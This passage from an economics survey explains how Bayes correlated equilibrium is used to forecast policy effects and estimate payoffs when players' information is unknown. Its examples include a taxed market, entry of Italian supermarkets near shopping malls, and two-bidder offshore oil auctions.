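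The same idea works in the market example. Treat each firm's output before and after the tax as two recommendations that it receives together. Each must be a best response in its own game given both recommendations. This adds two equations for the covariances between old and new outputs, and the covariance matrix of everything must again be positive semidefinite. The forecasts are:

| What the analyst assumes | Variance of individual output after the tax |
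|---|---|
| Nothing about information, no earlier data | 0 to 0.111 |
| Firms know at least as large a share of θ as the earlier data guarantee | 0.071 to 0.111 |
| Firms have exactly the information they had before | 0.0862 to 0.0873 |

The last range runs from the outcome when firms see x and y to the outcome when each firm sees a single canonical signal. The difference hardly matters for this policy, but it mattered more in the earlier example, where r fell from ½ to 0.

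Agents' information may not stay fixed when a tax is introduced. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, point out that announcing a new policy creates new signals through media reports and studies. They use Bayes correlated equilibrium to forecast outcomes when this happens.

### What the data must contain

All of these methods need a long record of observations, even when the population is large. Suppose an analyst of the running example sees every player's action in two years. In the first year, θ = 0 and the public noise is −1, and in the second, θ = 1 and the noise is 1. The average action is −0.4 in the first year and 1 in the second, so the analyst would estimate a response of 1.4 to each unit of θ instead of 0.6. More players would not correct this error, because the noise is public. Miyashita suggests using many firms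 of the same type to recover the distribution of actions at a given state, but he assumes that their signals are independent conditional on the state.

The researcher must also observe the state, at least afterwards. Bergemann and Morris give the example of stock market analysts, who may care about one another's recommendations. The researcher could use the shares' later performance as a proxy for θ, and could infer from it how much the analysts knew when they made their recommendations.

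If the analyst can never observe the state, they cannot measure c. They cannot determine even the sign of s, because reversing the signs of θ and s leaves all actions unchanged. If the variance of the state is known, |s| has a lower bound, because c cannot exceed σθ√w. In the running example σθ√w is 0.72, so with r = ½, |s| must be at least 0.42. The only restriction on r is the assumption that it is below 1.

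An analyst who knows the payoffs can infer much more. In the example, c = (v − rw)/s = 0.6, so records of actions alone reveal how closely the actions follow a state that the analyst never sees. This calculation requires knowing how different players' actions move together. If the analyst knows only the distribution of each player's own action, with v = 0.56, then c can be anywhere between 0.56 and 0.67. *Revealed Information* (2024) studies the same two kinds of data in games with finitely many players, and examines when a distribution of actions and a separately known distribution of the state could come from a single Bayes correlated equilibrium.

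### Supermarkets and shopping malls

Most empirical work with this equilibrium concept concerns games with a few players and a few actions, such as whether to enter a market. The unknowns are usually the players' own costs and profits, which the economist never observes. Earlier studies therefore had to assume what firms knew about each other, and some assumed that firms knew everything about their rivals' profits while others assumed that they knew only their own. Paul Grieco's *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* relaxed these assumptions by allowing for both public and private signals, and found in data on grocery stores that more restrictive assumptions can lead to qualitatively misleading forecasts.

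Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, assume only that each firm knows at least its own profitability and how its rivals' is distributed. Firms may have any additional information, and it may differ between firms and between markets. By the equivalence theorem, the payoffs that fit the data are those for which some Bayes correlated equilibrium produces the observed pattern of entry.

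Data on 484 local markets in Italy in 2013 have been used to study whether large shopping malls drive out supermarkets. The potential entrants fall into three groups: cooperatives, Italian chains and French chains. Under weak assumptions on information, the estimates do not show whether malls help or harm any of the three groups. If firms are instead assumed to know everything about one another's profits, malls appear to harm two of the three, and competition between supermarkets looks weaker.

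The estimates of the strength of competition differ because they depend on what the firms are assumed to have known. Suppose two chains both have a store in a small market. If each knew that the other would be there, neither can be doing the other much harm. If they did not know, competition may be fierce, and one or both may have been surprised. The economist sees the same two stores in either case, much as the analyst of an LQG game sees the same covariances for different values of r.

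Magnolfi and Roncoroni then ask what would happen in eight small markets with a mall but no supermarket if the mall were not there. The model in which firms know everything predicts that more supermarkets would enter. Under weak assumptions, entry could rise or fall. The method of Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, which holds the firms' unknown information fixed, narrows the forecast ranges by a fifth on average when payoffs are set at their best-fitting values. For most of these markets, it lowers both ends of the range for the expected number of entrants without the mall, so malls in small markets may even attract supermarkets.

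These ranges are wide mainly because many kinds of information are possible. Fixing payoffs at their best-fitting values shrinks the ranges by only 30 to 40% on average, so much of the uncertainty would remain even with better data on payoffs.

Some of this uncertainty goes away if firms can see what their rivals have done. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2021) considers markets in which decisions are public and no firm wants to change its own after seeing the others'. This rules out the surprised chains in the example above. Koh shows that the resulting limits on payoffs are never wider than those from Bayes correlated equilibrium. Any extra precision depends on assuming that the market has settled down.

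Statistical tests can also give wrong results when the analyst does not know what information the players have. Bergemann and Morris discuss a test by Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang that assumes players' private signals are independent. Under this assumption, correlated actions indicate that players are switching between several equilibria. An LQG game has a unique equilibrium, but shared errors in the players' signals still make their actions correlated, so the test would wrongly indicate multiple equilibria.

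### Auctions for oil

*Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2017) applies the approach to auctions in which the object has the same unknown value to every bidder. The economist sees the bids but not the value, and wants to know how values are distributed.

The method assigns each observed combination of bids a probability distribution over the value. These distributions must average to the proposed distribution of values, and no bidder may gain on average by changing a bid. The conditions are linear, so a computer can quickly check whether a proposed distribution fits the bids. The method allows bidders to have had different information in different auctions, because any average of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

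An economist can learn a lot about bidders' values from their bids, even without knowing what information the bidders had. Suppose that two bidders compete in each auction and the winning bid is always $100. The average value cannot be below $100, or bidders would lose money on average. It cannot be above $100 either, because a bidder could then win every time at a price just over $100 and make a larger profit. Tamer and colleagues prove that the average value in this case equals the winning bid. In their simulations, the economist can also infer the average value closely from the bids, but can learn little about how much values vary without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

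They then examine auctions of offshore oil tracts in Louisiana and Texas, using the 584 auctions with exactly two bidders, in which the average bid was $991 an acre. Assuming that values follow a normal distribution cut off at zero and at an upper limit, they find that its mean before the cut-off lies between zero and about $4,000 an acre, and its standard deviation between about zero and $6,000. The ranges are wide, but they allow for sampling error and any information the oil companies may have had.

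The same calculation can forecast revenue under different auction rules. Tamer and colleagues allow bidders' information to differ between the old and new auctions, so the forecast is the full range from the worst case to the best.
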